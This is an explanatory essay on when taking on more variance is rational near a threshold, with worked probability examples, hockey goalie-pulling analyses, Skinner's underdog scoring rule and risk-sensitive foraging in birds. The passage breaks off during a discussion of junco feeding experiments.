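# When increasing variance is rational: risky choices under good and bad default outcomes

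## When spread helps and when it hurts

Someone whose affairs are going well is usually right to accept a somewhat worse average result in exchange for a narrower range of outcomes. The opposite can be true for someone on course to fail. If the most likely result is a loss, an option with a wider range may offer the best chance of avoiding it, even when that option is worse on average. This reversal holds only under certain conditions, and people often invoke it when those conditions aren't met.

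### The vocabulary, on the way to a train

A commuter has to catch a train. The bus to the station always takes 30 minutes. Driving takes 20 minutes when the road is clear and 40 when it is jammed, with equal chances. Each possible journey time is an outcome. An option's average (also called its mean or expected value) is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The bus and the car both average 30 minutes, but they differ in variance, which measures how widely the outcomes spread around the average. Variance is the average of the outcomes' squared distances from the mean, which is 0 for the bus and 100 for the car. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the outcomes, so the car's is 10 minutes. The car is the high-variance option, and would be whatever its average.

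Suppose the commuter normally takes the bus. The bus journey is then her default outcome, meaning the possible results and their probabilities if she declines the gamble. If the train leaves in 35 minutes, she is certain to catch it by bus but has only a 50% chance by car. If it leaves in 25 minutes, she is certain to miss it by bus but still has a 50% chance by car. The departure time is a threshold, a level that separates success from failure, so arriving with ten minutes to spare counts the same as arriving with one. With 25 minutes left, she should drive even if a jam would make the journey 60 minutes. The car would then average 40 minutes, ten more than the bus. Those ten minutes are the mean cost of the gamble, which is how much worse an average she accepts in exchange for more variance.

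She can give them up cheerfully because minutes are not what she cares about. She cares about catching the train. Put a value of 1 on catching it and 0 on missing it, weight each value by its probability, and the car is worth 0.5 and the bus nothing. That weighted average of values is expected utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it for an act A as

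EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the person chooses A, and U(o) is the value of o to that person. The theory's advice is to choose the act with the highest total.

Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, not only on their order. It therefore depends on the shape of the curve that links results to their value. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. She assigns 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to staying dry with one and 0 to getting wet, so taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. If the three values are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4.

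### Which way the curve bends

That curve has the result on the horizontal axis and its value on the vertical axis. Spread makes no difference where the curve is a straight line. It helps where the curve steepens (is convex), because gaining a unit adds more value than losing one takes away. It hurts where the curve flattens (is concave), because the loss then outweighs the gain.

Isolating the effect of spread requires holding the average fixed. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, gave economists the standard tool for this, the mean-preserving spread, which moves some probability from the middle of a distribution to both ends without changing the average. Adding noise also increases risk while keeping the average the same, as when some of a lottery ticket's prizes are replaced with further lottery tickets, each worth the old prize on average. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved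 that both methods produce the same pairs of gambles, and that these are exactly the pairs in which everyone with a concave value curve likes the original gamble at least as much as the riskier one. *Increasing Risk: I. A Definition – Comment* (Leshno, Levy and Spector, 1997) corrected an error in their proof without changing any of the conclusions, and *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) gave a more direct construction for part of it.

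The result underneath is older. Jensen's inequality, named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, compares the average value of a gamble with the value of receiving its average for certain:

E[U(X)] ≤ U(E[X]) if U is concave, and E[U(X)] ≥ U(E[X]) if U is convex

Spread raises average value when value is a convex function of the result and lowers it when the function is concave. If value is the square of the result, a convex curve, a certain 2 is worth 4, while a coin flip between 1 and 3 is worth the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. If value is the square root of the result, a concave curve, a certain 4 is worth 2, while a coin flip between 0 and 8 is worth about 1.4.

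Many real value curves are convex in some ranges and concave in others. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that for any smooth curve of this kind, some spreads raise expected utility and others lower it. Someone with such a curve should therefore adopt neither "avoid risk" nor "seek risk" as a general policy, because whether a spread helps depends in large part on where the default outcome lies on the curve.

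### The threshold case

A threshold is the starkest example. The value is 0 below some level T and 1 from T upwards. Suppose that the result follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation σ. Any such result can be written as μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Success means μ + σZ ≥ T, and rearranging gives Z ≥ (T − μ)/σ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that Z falls below z, a quantity that any statistics package supplies, and the chance of success is

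P(success) = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

The chance of success depends on the distance from the average up to the threshold, divided by the standard deviation σ. If the average is below the threshold, this fraction is positive, and a larger σ shrinks it towards zero, which raises the chance of success. If the average is above the threshold, the fraction is negative, and a larger σ raises it towards zero, which lowers the chance of success.

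| Average compared with the threshold | Chance of success, σ = 1 | Chance of success, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units above | 98% | 84% |
| 1 unit above | 84% | 69% |
| level with it | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit below | 16% | 31% |
| 2 units below | 2% | 16% |
| 3 units below | 0.1% | 7% |

When the average is one unit above the threshold, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of success from 84% to 69%. When the average is one unit below, the same doubling raises the chance from 16% to 31%. The table also shows the point at which the doubling stops helping. If it lowers the average from one unit below the threshold to two, the chance of success is 16% again. In general, a gambler whose average is d units below the threshold, and who multiplies the standard deviation by k, breaks even if the average falls by (k − 1) × d, so people who are further behind can accept a larger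 drop.

With a bell curve, increasing σ raises the chance of success for someone below the threshold toward 50% but never past it, so spread alone cannot make success more likely than failure. For someone far below the threshold, a large relative increase in the chance of success can still be a small absolute one. At three units below, doubling the spread multiplies the chance about fifty times but adds less than seven percentage points.

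Often a person could use the same effort to raise the average instead. In the blog post *Another take on high variance strategies*, MacIver compared the two options by calculating how fast (T − μ)/σ falls when μ or σ rises a little. Raising σ helps more only if T > μ + σ, meaning the threshold is more than one standard deviation above the average. For example, if σ = 1 and the average is three units below the threshold, adding one unit to σ raises the chance of success to 7%, while adding one unit to the average raises it to 2%. If the average is only one unit below, adding to σ gives 31% and adding to the average gives 50%. So a moderately bad position is usually a reason to get better at the task, where that is possible.

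Skinner and Goldman (2015), in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball*, give an example where two strategies have the same average score but different spreads. You challenge a friend to a contest of ten shots each, in which free throws are worth two points. You make 60% of your free throws and 40% of your three-point shots, so you average 12 points either way, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points for free throws and 4.65 for three-pointers. They advise shooting three-pointers if your friend will probably score 15, and free throws if your friend will probably score 8. If those scores are treated as targets to reach, you have a 37% chance of scoring at least 15 with three-pointers and 17% with free throws. Your chance of scoring at least 8 is 83% with three-pointers and 95% with free throws. They add that in real games an underdog may have to give up some expected points to get more variance.

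The economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety first" rule for investors in 1952. *Comment: "Safety First – An Expected Utility Principle"* (2009) describes its objective as economic survival, which means choosing the portfolio with the smallest probability of disaster. For normally distributed returns, this is the portfolio whose average return is the most standard deviations above the disaster level. Investors tend to start above that level. Those who start well above it are in the top rows of the table, where more spread only raises the probability of disaster.

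### Why a bad default is not enough

The table does not imply that people in a bad position should gamble. In the case of poverty, the oldest paper on the subject suggests the opposite. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), a translation of a 1738 Latin paper by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, assumes that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's existing wealth. This assumption produces a logarithmic value curve, which is concave at every level of wealth.

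Bernoulli considers a player who owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 on a fair, even bet, and so will end with 50 or 150. On the logarithmic curve, that prospect is worth the same as having √(50 × 150), a little under 87 ducats, for sure. Taking the bet is therefore equivalent to losing more than 13 ducats. For a player with 200 ducats, the same bet is equivalent to losing about six. By Bernoulli's formula, the first player can risk at most about 33 ducats for an even chance of winning 50, while the second can risk 40, so the poorer player, whose default is worse, has more reason to be cautious.

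Unlike in the train example, there is no level of wealth at which the poor player's failure turns into success. Each ducat lost simply hurts more than the last. Ordinary speech uses "desperate" both for being low on a concave curve, as this player is, and for being just short of a threshold.

Bernoulli described the exception with a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, and so values a gain of 2,000 more highly than a poorer man would. Suppose the prisoner wants only freedom, and someone offers him a 40% chance of doubling his money and a 60% chance of losing it all. He loses 400 ducats on average by taking the bet, but his chance of freedom rises from zero to 40%, so he should take it. Bernoulli dismissed such examples as "exceedingly rare exceptions". He may have been right about ordinary household money, but they are common in contests, where only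 winning counts.

A convex stretch of the value curve can also make risk-taking rational, even without a sharp threshold. Appelbaum and Katz, in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*, recall the curve that Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage drew in 1948, which is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at the top. A person near the lower bend can sensibly buy both house insurance and a lottery ticket at unfair prices, because the insurance protects against a loss in the first concave part and the ticket offers a gain across the convex part. A success curve can have a softer threshold if it is S-shaped, so that the chance of success climbs slowly, then fast, then slowly again, instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

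The remaining source of convexity is a floor, a level below which further losses do not matter to the decision-maker. Suppose someone stands one unit above a floor at zero and can take a fair bet to win or lose three. The bet would leave them at 4 or −2, but they count −2 as 0, so it is worth 2 to them on average, twice the value of standing still. A floor favors risk by limiting the losses that matter to the decision-maker, rather than by making gains unusually valuable as a threshold does. The two units below zero may still be a real loss to somebody else.

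### When failure is not the worst result

The simple threshold case implicitly assumes a floor, since every result below T scores 0 no matter how far it falls short. This assumption is often false, because a person who fails still has something to lose.

Success is still worth 1 and ordinary failure 0, but there is now a third outcome, disaster, which is worse than failure by an amount D. For the person one unit below the threshold, doubling the spread raises the chance of success from 16% to 31%. If it also adds a 5% chance of disaster, expected utility changes by 0.15 × 1 − 0.05 × D, which is positive only when D is less than 3. So the gamble is worth taking only if disaster is less than three times as far below ordinary failure as success is above it. With a 1% chance of disaster, the limit would be fifteen times, and with a 10% chance, one and a half.

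On a bell curve, increasing the spread to make success more likely also makes disaster more likely. If disaster begins 3.3 units below the average, its chance is about one in 2,000 with a standard deviation of 1 and about one in 20 with a standard deviation of 2. The same doubling that nearly doubled the chance of success makes disaster about a hundred times as likely. This is tail risk, the chance of outcomes far from the average, especially very bad ones. The risk is greater still when the tails are fatter than a bell curve's.

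So far, spread has mattered only because the value curve bends. Some philosophers and economists think this ignores people's attitudes to risk itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the complaint with two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy each of several cups equally but hates to gamble with a guaranteed one. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility theory has to give both the same flattening curve, even though the second drinker's reason is a dislike of risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative lets people give less weight to benefits that they get only in the luckier cases. It replaces the probability p of getting those benefits with a weight r(p), which is lower than p for a cautious person.

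The dispute matters very little when the only possible outcomes are success and failure. The weight r(p) never falls as p rises, so even a very cautious person has no reason to prefer a 16% chance of success to a 31% chance. The dispute matters a great deal when disaster is also possible. If we take r(p) = p² as an example of caution, the extra chance of success has a weight of 0.31² − 0.16², about 0.07, while the 5% chance of disaster has a weight of 1 − 0.95², about 0.10. The gamble is then worth taking only if the disaster is less than about 0.7 times as bad as success is good, compared with the earlier limit of three times. Critics reply that people who choose this way can end up contradicting their own earlier plans or turning down free information. This disagreement is unsettled, and someone who accepts Buchak's view should treat every favourable verdict on a gamble with a bad tail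 as an upper limit on how favourable it is.

### What variance fails to measure

Variance counts equal deviations above and below the average the same way. For example, a ticket that loses 1 with 90% probability and wins 9 with 10% probability has the same average (zero) and the same variance (9) as its mirror image, which wins 1 with 90% probability and loses 9 with 10%. A person who needs to gain 5 has a 10% chance with the first ticket and none with the second. A person who needs to gain only 1 should take the second, which succeeds nine times in ten. Someone who would be ruined by a loss of 5 can play the first ticket safely but has a 10% chance of ruin with the second. For Bernoulli's logarithmic player with 10 ducats, playing the first ticket is as bad as losing 0.3 of a ducat for certain, and playing the second is as bad as losing 1.3.

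Rothschild and Stiglitz proposed their definition with this weakness in mind. A mean-preserving spread of a gamble always has a larger variance than the original, but a gamble with a larger variance than another need not be a mean-preserving spread of it. They show that for any concave value curve other than a quadratic one, ranking by variance and ranking by expected utility give different orders for some gambles with equal averages. However, their own measure leaves many pairs of gambles unranked, including the two tickets above.

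The shape of the distribution can matter even in the friendly shooting contest. If the target rises from 15 points to 16, the three-pointers lose their advantage, and both options have about a 17% chance of success. Scores built from three-pointers come in multiples of three, so the shooter now needs 18. MacIver's *Relaxing some assumptions from the "high variance strategies" post* finds that shape also matters when a group of people attack one problem and only the best attempt counts. If each result is normally distributed, a large enough group does better by raising the spread than by raising the average. If each result can only be one standard deviation above or below the average, raising the spread is never the better choice, however large the group, because no result can be further from the average than that. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts Roy's rule to investment returns that are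 not normal, using a correction that accounts for features of the distribution beyond its variance. The formula with Φ therefore predicts the direction of the effect well, but it predicts the size poorly when the shape of the tails is unknown.

### Telling a better average from a wider spread

People defend bold choices with two arguments that sound alike, that the gamble is better on average and that its spread is useful. An even chance of losing 100 or winning 300 has an average gain of 100, so most people who can afford the loss should take it despite the spread, whether their prospects are good or bad. A 75% chance of losing 100 with a 25% chance of winning 200 has an average loss of 25. It makes sense only for someone who badly needs the 200, because the spread gives them a chance of getting it.

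A simple test separates them: replace the gamble with a certain payment equal to its average. The first gambler would gladly take a certain 100. The second has no use for a certain loss of 25. When the default is itself a certain result d, the test splits the whole gain into two parts:

E[U(X)] − U(d) = (U(E[X]) − U(d)) + (E[U(X)] − U(E[X]))

The first bracket is the gain from a better average, and the second is the gain from spread, whose sign is given by Jensen's inequality. When the default is uncertain, we can separate the two gains by first changing the average while keeping the old spread, then widening the spread. Suppose again that a person is one unit below the threshold, and that the gamble doubles the standard deviation but lowers the average by half a unit. The lower average alone would cut the chance of success from 16% to 7%. The wider spread then raises it to 23%. On these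 numbers the gamble is worth taking, entirely because of the wider spread.

Six questions bring this arithmetic to bear on a real decision.

1. What happens by default? Extra spread hurts a person who is one unit above the threshold exactly as much as it helps a person who is one unit below.
2. Is there a threshold or a floor? Without one, or some other convex stretch in the value curve, a bad default is no reason to gamble, as Bernoulli's poorer player shows.
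3. What does the gamble cost on average? A mean cost can cancel the benefit of spread, and a negative one means that the gamble may need no argument from spread at all.
4. Who bears the worst outcomes? A floor under the decision-maker may be a hole under other people, and a bet can be rational for the one who places it and bad for everyone taken together.
5. Can the decision-maker repeat the bet or undo it? Over many independent rounds luck tends to even out while the mean cost keeps adding up. A bet that someone can undo is far more attractive, because they keep the good results and go back to the default after the bad ones.
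6. How well does anyone know the default? Someone who thinks it equally likely that the average lies one unit above the threshold or one unit below has a 50% chance of success, and doubling the spread leaves it at 50%. Any mean cost, or any added chance of disaster, then makes the gamble a mistake.

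## A hockey team that is losing late in the game

An ice hockey team normally plays with five skaters and a goalkeeper, or goalie. When a team is behind with little time left, its coach can "pull the goalie", which means replacing him with a sixth attacker. The team becomes more likely to score, but its opponents can shoot at an empty net. Art Ross, coach of the Boston Bruins, introduced the tactic to the National Hockey League (NHL) in 1931. The decision is close to a pure threshold case because a losing team gets no points in the standings, whether it loses by one goal or three.

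Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, calculated scoring chances from the 2015–16 NHL season. With both goalies on the ice, each team had a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. With one goalie pulled, the team with six attackers had a 1.97% chance and its opponents had a 4.30% chance. Pulling the goalie triples a team's scoring rate and multiplies its opponents' by more than six. Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020), which covers seven seasons, reports a similar rate for the team with six attackers, at just under 6.5 goals an hour, or about 1.8% per ten seconds.

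At those rates, a team without its goalie loses ground at about 0.14 goals a minute against an evenly matched opponent, and the variance of the goal difference is nearly five times as large as with the goalie in. A coach who cared about goal difference would never pull the goalie. But the standings use goal difference only as a last tie-breaker, so a team trailing by one goal has little more to lose if it concedes again, and it ties the game if it scores.

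### Working back from the final whistle

Asness and Brown ask how early a trailing team should pull its goalie. They measure success in standings points, with 2 for a win, 0 for a loss in normal time and 1.5 for a tie after sixty minutes. A tie is worth 1.5 because each team is sure of one point and has an even chance of a second in overtime. They argue that the exact value of a tie affects how much is at stake but not when the team should pull its goalie.

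They solve the problem backwards, a method known as dynamic programming. At the final whistle the value of every score is known. Ten seconds earlier, three things can happen: the team scores, its opponents score, or nobody does. Write V(S, t) for the points a team can expect when its goal difference is S, t seconds remain, and it makes the best choices from then on. Its two options are worth

Keep the goalie: 0.9870 × V(S, t − 10) + 0.0065 × V(S + 1, t − 10) + 0.0065 × V(S − 1, t − 10)

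Pull the goalie: 0.9373 × V(S, t − 10) + 0.0197 × V(S + 1, t − 10) + 0.0430 × V(S − 1, t − 10)

and V(S, t) is the larger of the two. For a team one goal down with ten seconds left, keeping the goalie is worth 0.0065 × 1.5, about 0.01 points, and pulling him is worth 0.0197 × 1.5, about 0.03. Those answers feed into the calculation for twenty seconds, where pulling at once is worth 0.057 points and waiting ten seconds is worth 0.039. Repeating the step back through the game, Asness and Brown found that pulling stays ahead until 6:10 remain. At 6:20 the team should still keep its goalie.

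Whether pulling the goalie helps a losing team depends on how much time is left, because it affects both who scores next and whether anyone does. Each team is equally likely to score next with both goalies in, but the opponents score next 69% of the time when one is pulled. A team with plenty of time can wait for the even chance, but a team with one minute left cannot, because the chance that anyone scores in that minute is less than 8% with both goalies in, compared with 32% with one out.

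The table applies the same scoring rates to a team that is one goal down with 6:10 left and gives the chances for the next goal before the game ends.

| When the coach pulls the goalie | Team scores next | Opponents score next | Nobody scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 19% | 19% | 62% |
| With 1:00 left | 23% | 31% | 45% |
| With 4:00 left | 29% | 53% | 18% |
| At once, with 6:10 left | 29% | 62% | 9% |

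Most of the benefit of pulling the goalie early comes from doing it before the last minute. Whether the team does it with four minutes left or six makes almost no difference. The full model favors six because a team that concedes with several minutes left can still score twice.

A team that is two goals down should pull its goalie with 13:00 left. If it then scores, it should put him back in until 6:10 remains. A team three goals down should pull its goalie with 23:40 left, in the second of the three periods, and a team down four or more can do so at any time. A team four goals behind early in the first period can expect 0.09 points if it keeps its goalie in and 0.14 if it pulls him. Asness and Brown admit that their simplifications are much less reliable in a case like that.

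Their scoring rates also may not hold over a longer stretch. They come from an era when six-on-five play was mostly a short burst at the end of a game, and teams tend to use their best forwards for it. Nobody can keep the same forwards on the ice for six minutes. By Asness and Brown's own checks, if the chance of scoring with six attackers were 25% lower, the right time to pull the goalie would be with about four minutes left. The chance would have to be 60% lower, hardly better than with five skaters, before the last minute became the right time. Their first draft also had both six-on-five rates about 40% too low, and correcting them moved the answer only from 5:40 to 6:10.

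The general level of scoring matters more. If every scoring rate doubled, the right time to pull the goalie would be with about three minutes left. If every rate halved, it would be with more than twelve left, because a team that scores less often needs longer to get a goal. This helps explain why several studies from the 1980s and early 1990s, when teams scored more, recommended pulling the goalie with between about one and a half and four minutes left. All of them still recommended doing so earlier than coaches did at the time.

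The model also does not account for where the puck is. Zaman and Tan added the puck's position in *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*. They assumed that a team cannot concede in the next ten seconds if the puck is in its attacking zone, and cannot score in that time if the puck is in its own zone. After ten seconds, the puck could again be anywhere. They also assumed that a coach who changes his mind after pulling the goalie must wait a minute, the average time between face-offs, to get him back. For a team one goal down, the time to pull the goalie became 9:10 before the end with the puck in the attacking zone, 5:30 with it in the middle and ten seconds with it in the team's own zone.

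Ten safe seconds can move the best time to pull the goalie by more than three minutes. Around that time, pulling him and leaving him in are almost equally good, so a small advantage is enough to tip the choice. In practice, it makes sense to start looking for an attacking face-off with about nine minutes left, and to be less particular as time runs out.

### What coaches do, and whether it works

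For most of the tactic's history, coaches waited far longer to pull their goalies than is optimal in any of these models. According to TSN (2018), they customarily did it with about 70 seconds left when one goal down and about 100 seconds left when further behind. The average time remaining when teams pulled their goalies rose from 1:13 in the 2013–14 season to 1:46 in 2019–20, then fell to 1:37 in the season under way in March 2021, according to data analyst Meghan Hall's figures in The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier*.

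Since then, the evidence has mostly been what coaches say. The former NHL assistant coach Dan Lambert (2026), in *Coaches Room difficulty of protecting leads*, writes that teams now pull the goalie earlier because of analytics. He recommends doing so with about 2:30 left when down one goal and 4:00 to 4:30 left when down two. These are recommendations, not measured averages, but even they leave less than half as much time as Asness and Brown's. Daily Faceoff's *Goodbye, goals* counts a record 519 empty-net goals in 2024–25, nearly three times the number twenty years before.

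Pulling the goalie usually fails. Hockey Graphs found that teams one goal down avoided losing in normal time in about 15% of games, and teams two down in about 1%. No team three goals down managed it in seven seasons. The 15% is close to what the model would predict, since it gives a team a 14% chance of scoring the next goal if it plays the last ninety seconds with six attackers, and about 6% if it keeps its goalie in.

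Urban Affairs' *Is it Time for NHL Coaches to Stop Pulling Their Goalies* looks at 70 games involving the Edmonton Oilers in which one side pulled its goalie, but it does not compare the results with what would have happened if the goalie had stayed in. Only four of the games produced a tying goal, and in 36 the leading team scored into the empty net. But the teams that pulled their goalies were already losing, so most of the 66 that failed to tie would have lost anyway. Teams that pulled their goalies scored nine goals in about 98 minutes of play. At the ordinary even-strength rate, they would have scored about four.

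Asness and Brown estimate that pulling the goalie at the best time, rather than never, is worth 0.05 points a game, or about four points over an 82-game season. Coaches already pull their goalies, so they would gain less than that by improving their timing. The statisticians David Beaudoin and Tim Swartz simulated millions of games and estimated that a team could gain 1 to 1.5 points a season over the practice of about 2010. They added that the advantage would disappear if every team did the same.

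In *Does Pulling the Goalie Lead to a Playoff Appearance*, Dunkleberger looked for the effect in six NHL seasons. He compared each team with itself across seasons and found no statistically significant relationship between its share of well-timed pulls and either its points or its chance of reaching the playoffs. This is weak evidence against the models, because luck alone moves a team's total by roughly eight points a season, and an effect of one or two points is hard to detect in fewer than 200 team totals. It does count against any claim that goalie timing often decides who makes the playoffs.

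### The underdog's condition

Hockey can be solved by working backwards because few goals are scored and the choice is a simple one. The physicist Brian Skinner, who later co-wrote the free-throw example in the previous section, gave a more general rule. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, treats both teams' final scores as uncertain, with averages μ and μ_opp and standard deviations σ and σ_opp. If many plays remain and each is independent of the others, the difference between the scores roughly follows a bell curve, and the chance of winning depends only on

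Z = (μ − μ_opp) / √(σ² + σ_opp²)

A team should choose the strategy with the highest Z. The formula for Z is the earlier threshold formula, but the threshold is now the opponent's score, which also varies. For an underdog, Z is negative, and its size is the expected deficit divided by the standard deviation. The underdog should therefore accept a larger expected deficit whenever the standard deviation grows by a larger proportion than the deficit does.

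Skinner's example is a basketball team that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. Its opponent shoots only two-pointers and makes 55% of them. The team averages 1.0 points per possession (one turn with the ball) when it shoots two-pointers and 0.9 when it shoots three-pointers, while the opponent averages 1.1. A shot worth v points that goes in with probability p has variance v²p(1 − p), which is 1.00 for the team's two-pointer, 1.89 for its three-pointer and 0.99 for the opponent's two-pointer.

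Suppose the team is eight points behind and each side has ten possessions left. If it shoots twos, it can expect to lose by 9 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If it shoots threes, it can expect to lose by 10, with a standard deviation of 5.4. Threes increase the expected deficit by 11% and the standard deviation by 20%, so the team should shoot them, which raises its chance of winning from about 2.2% to 3.1%. If it is only three points behind, threes increase the expected deficit by 25%, from 4 to 5, while the standard deviation still grows by 20%. The team should then stay with twos, which give it about an 18% chance of winning.

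For this basketball team, threes become the better choice when the deficit is more than 0.39 times the number of possessions left. A team down eight should shoot them with ten possessions left but not with thirty. This is because the average number of points lost by shooting threes grows in proportion to the number of possessions, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A hockey coach down one goal in the first period should keep his goalie on the ice for much the same reason.

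An underdog can also play for fewer possessions. In Skinner's calculations, a weaker basketball team that is level or slightly behind can gain by using all 24 seconds of each possession, because the better team then has fewer chances to use its advantage. Favorites should reduce variance. If a leading team must choose between giving its opponent one point for certain and giving it a 50% chance of two, it should give up the one point.

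Hockey coaches act as if they accept the part of this rule that applies to the leading team. HockeyBuzz's *Playing to Win or Playing Not to Lose* (2026) tracked two NHL seasons and found that all 32 teams gave their top three scoring forwards less five-on-five ice time when ahead than when behind. The teams that rested them most also held their leads best. This is only a correlation. A team with many good players can more easily rest its stars, and it would probably protect leads better anyway.

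Skinner's rule has limits. Defenders adjust to a shot they see often, so its success rate falls with use. The bell curve also fits badly when the result depends on one or two rare successes. Skinner found this with the "Hail Mary", a very long pass in American football, and goals in the last minutes of a hockey game are rare in the same way. In those cases it is safer to work through the possible outcomes one by one.

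### Why coaches wait too long

Asness and Brown suggest that coaches are rewarded for looking like good coaches, which is not quite the same as winning. A coach who pulls his goalie at 0–2 with ten minutes left and loses 0–5 will be blamed, while one who waits until the final minute and loses 1–2 can say that his players worked hard and were unlucky. People also notice a harmful action more readily than a harmful failure to act, and they judge both against what other coaches do. Skinner similarly writes in a note that a strategy with a lower chance of winning may still protect a coach from an embarrassing loss that would cost him his job.

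Even a small harm to his reputation can make a coach wait too long to pull the goalie. In the table above, doing so with 6:10 left instead of 1:00 makes the team about 5 percentage points more likely to score next and its opponents about 31 points more likely. A coach would therefore prefer to wait if the next goal against hurt him even a sixth as much as an equalizer helped him. Conceding another goal makes almost no difference to the team, which is already losing, but it can still hurt the coach, so he takes too little risk. Leaders who expect to lose their position anyway can instead be tempted to take too much.

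There is some evidence that coaches face this kind of criticism. In the autumn of 2018, Jim Montgomery of the Dallas Stars pulled his goalie with just under eight minutes left and his team two goals down. The Stars lost 4–1, and iNFOnews' *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier* reports that the decision raised eyebrows, although it was more cautious than Asness and Brown's advice. *Yes, The Blue Jackets Should Keep Pulling Their Goalie* (Newland, 2026) reports that some fans in Columbus complained that their coach pulled the goalie too early, others that he did it too late, and others that there was no point in doing it at all. These complaints show that a coach can expect criticism, but not that he pulls his goalie later because of it.

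If coaches were trading points against embarrassment, they should pull the goalie earlier when points are especially valuable. Hockey Graphs found no sign of this. From December onward, teams within two points of a playoff place pulled no earlier than others, and there was no lasting difference between the playoffs and the regular season. This may be because a heavy defeat is also more embarrassing in an important game, but coaches simply believing that the last ninety seconds is the right time would also explain it.

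Coaches give different reasons. iNFOnews quotes Mike Sullivan of Pittsburgh as saying that the number of variables makes the perfect time hard to quantify. Mike Yeo of St. Louis talked about momentum, and Mike Babcock of Toronto about the rotation of his forwards. These are sensible reasons for moving a pull by a minute or so, or for waiting until the puck is at the right end, but they do not explain why the average pull comes with 1:46 left. Even if the six-attacker scoring rate fell by 25%, the best time would still be with about four minutes left. Asness and Brown also wonder whether coaches are reluctant to spoil the entertainment, since a very early pull often settles the game early.

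The slow pace of change is the better evidence that coaches worry about their reputations. Researchers had recommended earlier pulls since the 1970s, and a 1976 study cited in Zone Coverage's *Why does Dean Evason pull the goalie so early in games* put the best time at 2:30 for a team one goal down. Newspapers and fans had taken up the argument by about 2014, yet the average pull time moved by only about half a minute over the next six seasons. If coaches had merely been misinformed, they could have changed much faster. Fear of standing out would explain the delay, because each coach would move only a little ahead of the others, and each small move would make the next one look less strange. The Ringer's *How Hockey's Golden Age of Goalie Goals Explains the State of Sports* (2025) describes resistance fading in this way as teams, journalists and fans absorbed the mathematics. However, old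 habits could also make change slow. A direct test would compare how long coaches keep their jobs after heavy defeats that followed an early pull with how long they keep them after ordinary narrow defeats. Neither Asness and Brown nor Hockey Graphs attempted this.

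## Animals that cannot survive on an average meal

A small bird in winter has to eat enough by dusk to survive the night, when it cannot feed. This is a threshold, like the tying goal for a hockey team that is one goal behind. Birds, unlike coaches, have no reputation to protect, so if natural selection has favored good choices, they might gamble at the right time more reliably.

The biologist David Stephens turned this idea into a model in 1981. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, describe how it works. A bird has energy reserves x₀ and time t left to feed, and it needs reserves of T by dusk. It picks one of two food sources and stays with it all day. Both yield energy at the same average rate g, but one is more variable. If its total intake follows a bell curve, the bird is more likely to survive on the variable source when

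x₀ + g × t < T

and on the steady source when the left side is larger than T. This is the threshold formula again, with food in place of points. Biologists call it the energy-budget rule. A bird whose average intake will meet its need has a positive budget and should feed steadily, while a bird whose average intake falls short has a negative budget and should gamble.

Suppose a bird has ten feeding visits left before dusk. One patch gives four seeds on every visit. The other gives either one seed or seven, with equal chances, so it also averages four. If the bird needs 34 seeds to survive, it is certain to get them on the steady patch and has an 83% chance on the variable one. If it needs 46, it is certain to die on the steady patch but has a 38% chance of surviving on the variable one. The variable patch would still be the better choice for a bird that needs 46 seeds if it gave either nothing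 or seven, an average of only 3.5, because the bird would have a 17% chance of surviving.

An early objection was that such gambles must be rare, because a bird should take one only on a day when it will probably die anyway. In *Risky Theories*, Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) explain that this conclusion follows from assuming that the bird stays with one source all day. If it can switch, the bird that needs 46 seeds should use the variable patch until it is six seeds ahead of the average, then move to the constant patch. This raises its chance of survival from 38% to 55%, because it can't lose its lead after it switches.

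### Juncos at two feeding stations

Caraco, Martindale and Whittam published the first direct test in 1980. They had yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American sparrows, choose repeatedly between a feeding station that always gave the same number of millet seeds and one that gave a variable number. The experimenters changed the birds' energy budgets by altering how long the birds went without food beforehand and waited between trials. The same birds preferred the steady station when they could expect to get enough energy for the day and the variable one when they could not.

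The rule predicts this switch, but Kacelnik and Bateson found a flaw in the design. To keep the birds' rate of intake constant, the experimenters made the wait after each meal proportional to its size. At the variable station, both the amount of food and the delay before the next meal therefore varied, and animals respond very differently to the two.

In 1990, Caraco and colleagues used temperature to change how much energy juncos needed. They offered four seeds at one station and either one or seven at the other. The birds chose the variable station 60% of the time at 1°C and 37% of the time at 19°C. This shift fits the rule that an animal should gamble when an average meal would not keep it alive, but the rule on its own predicts that a bird will always choose the better station.

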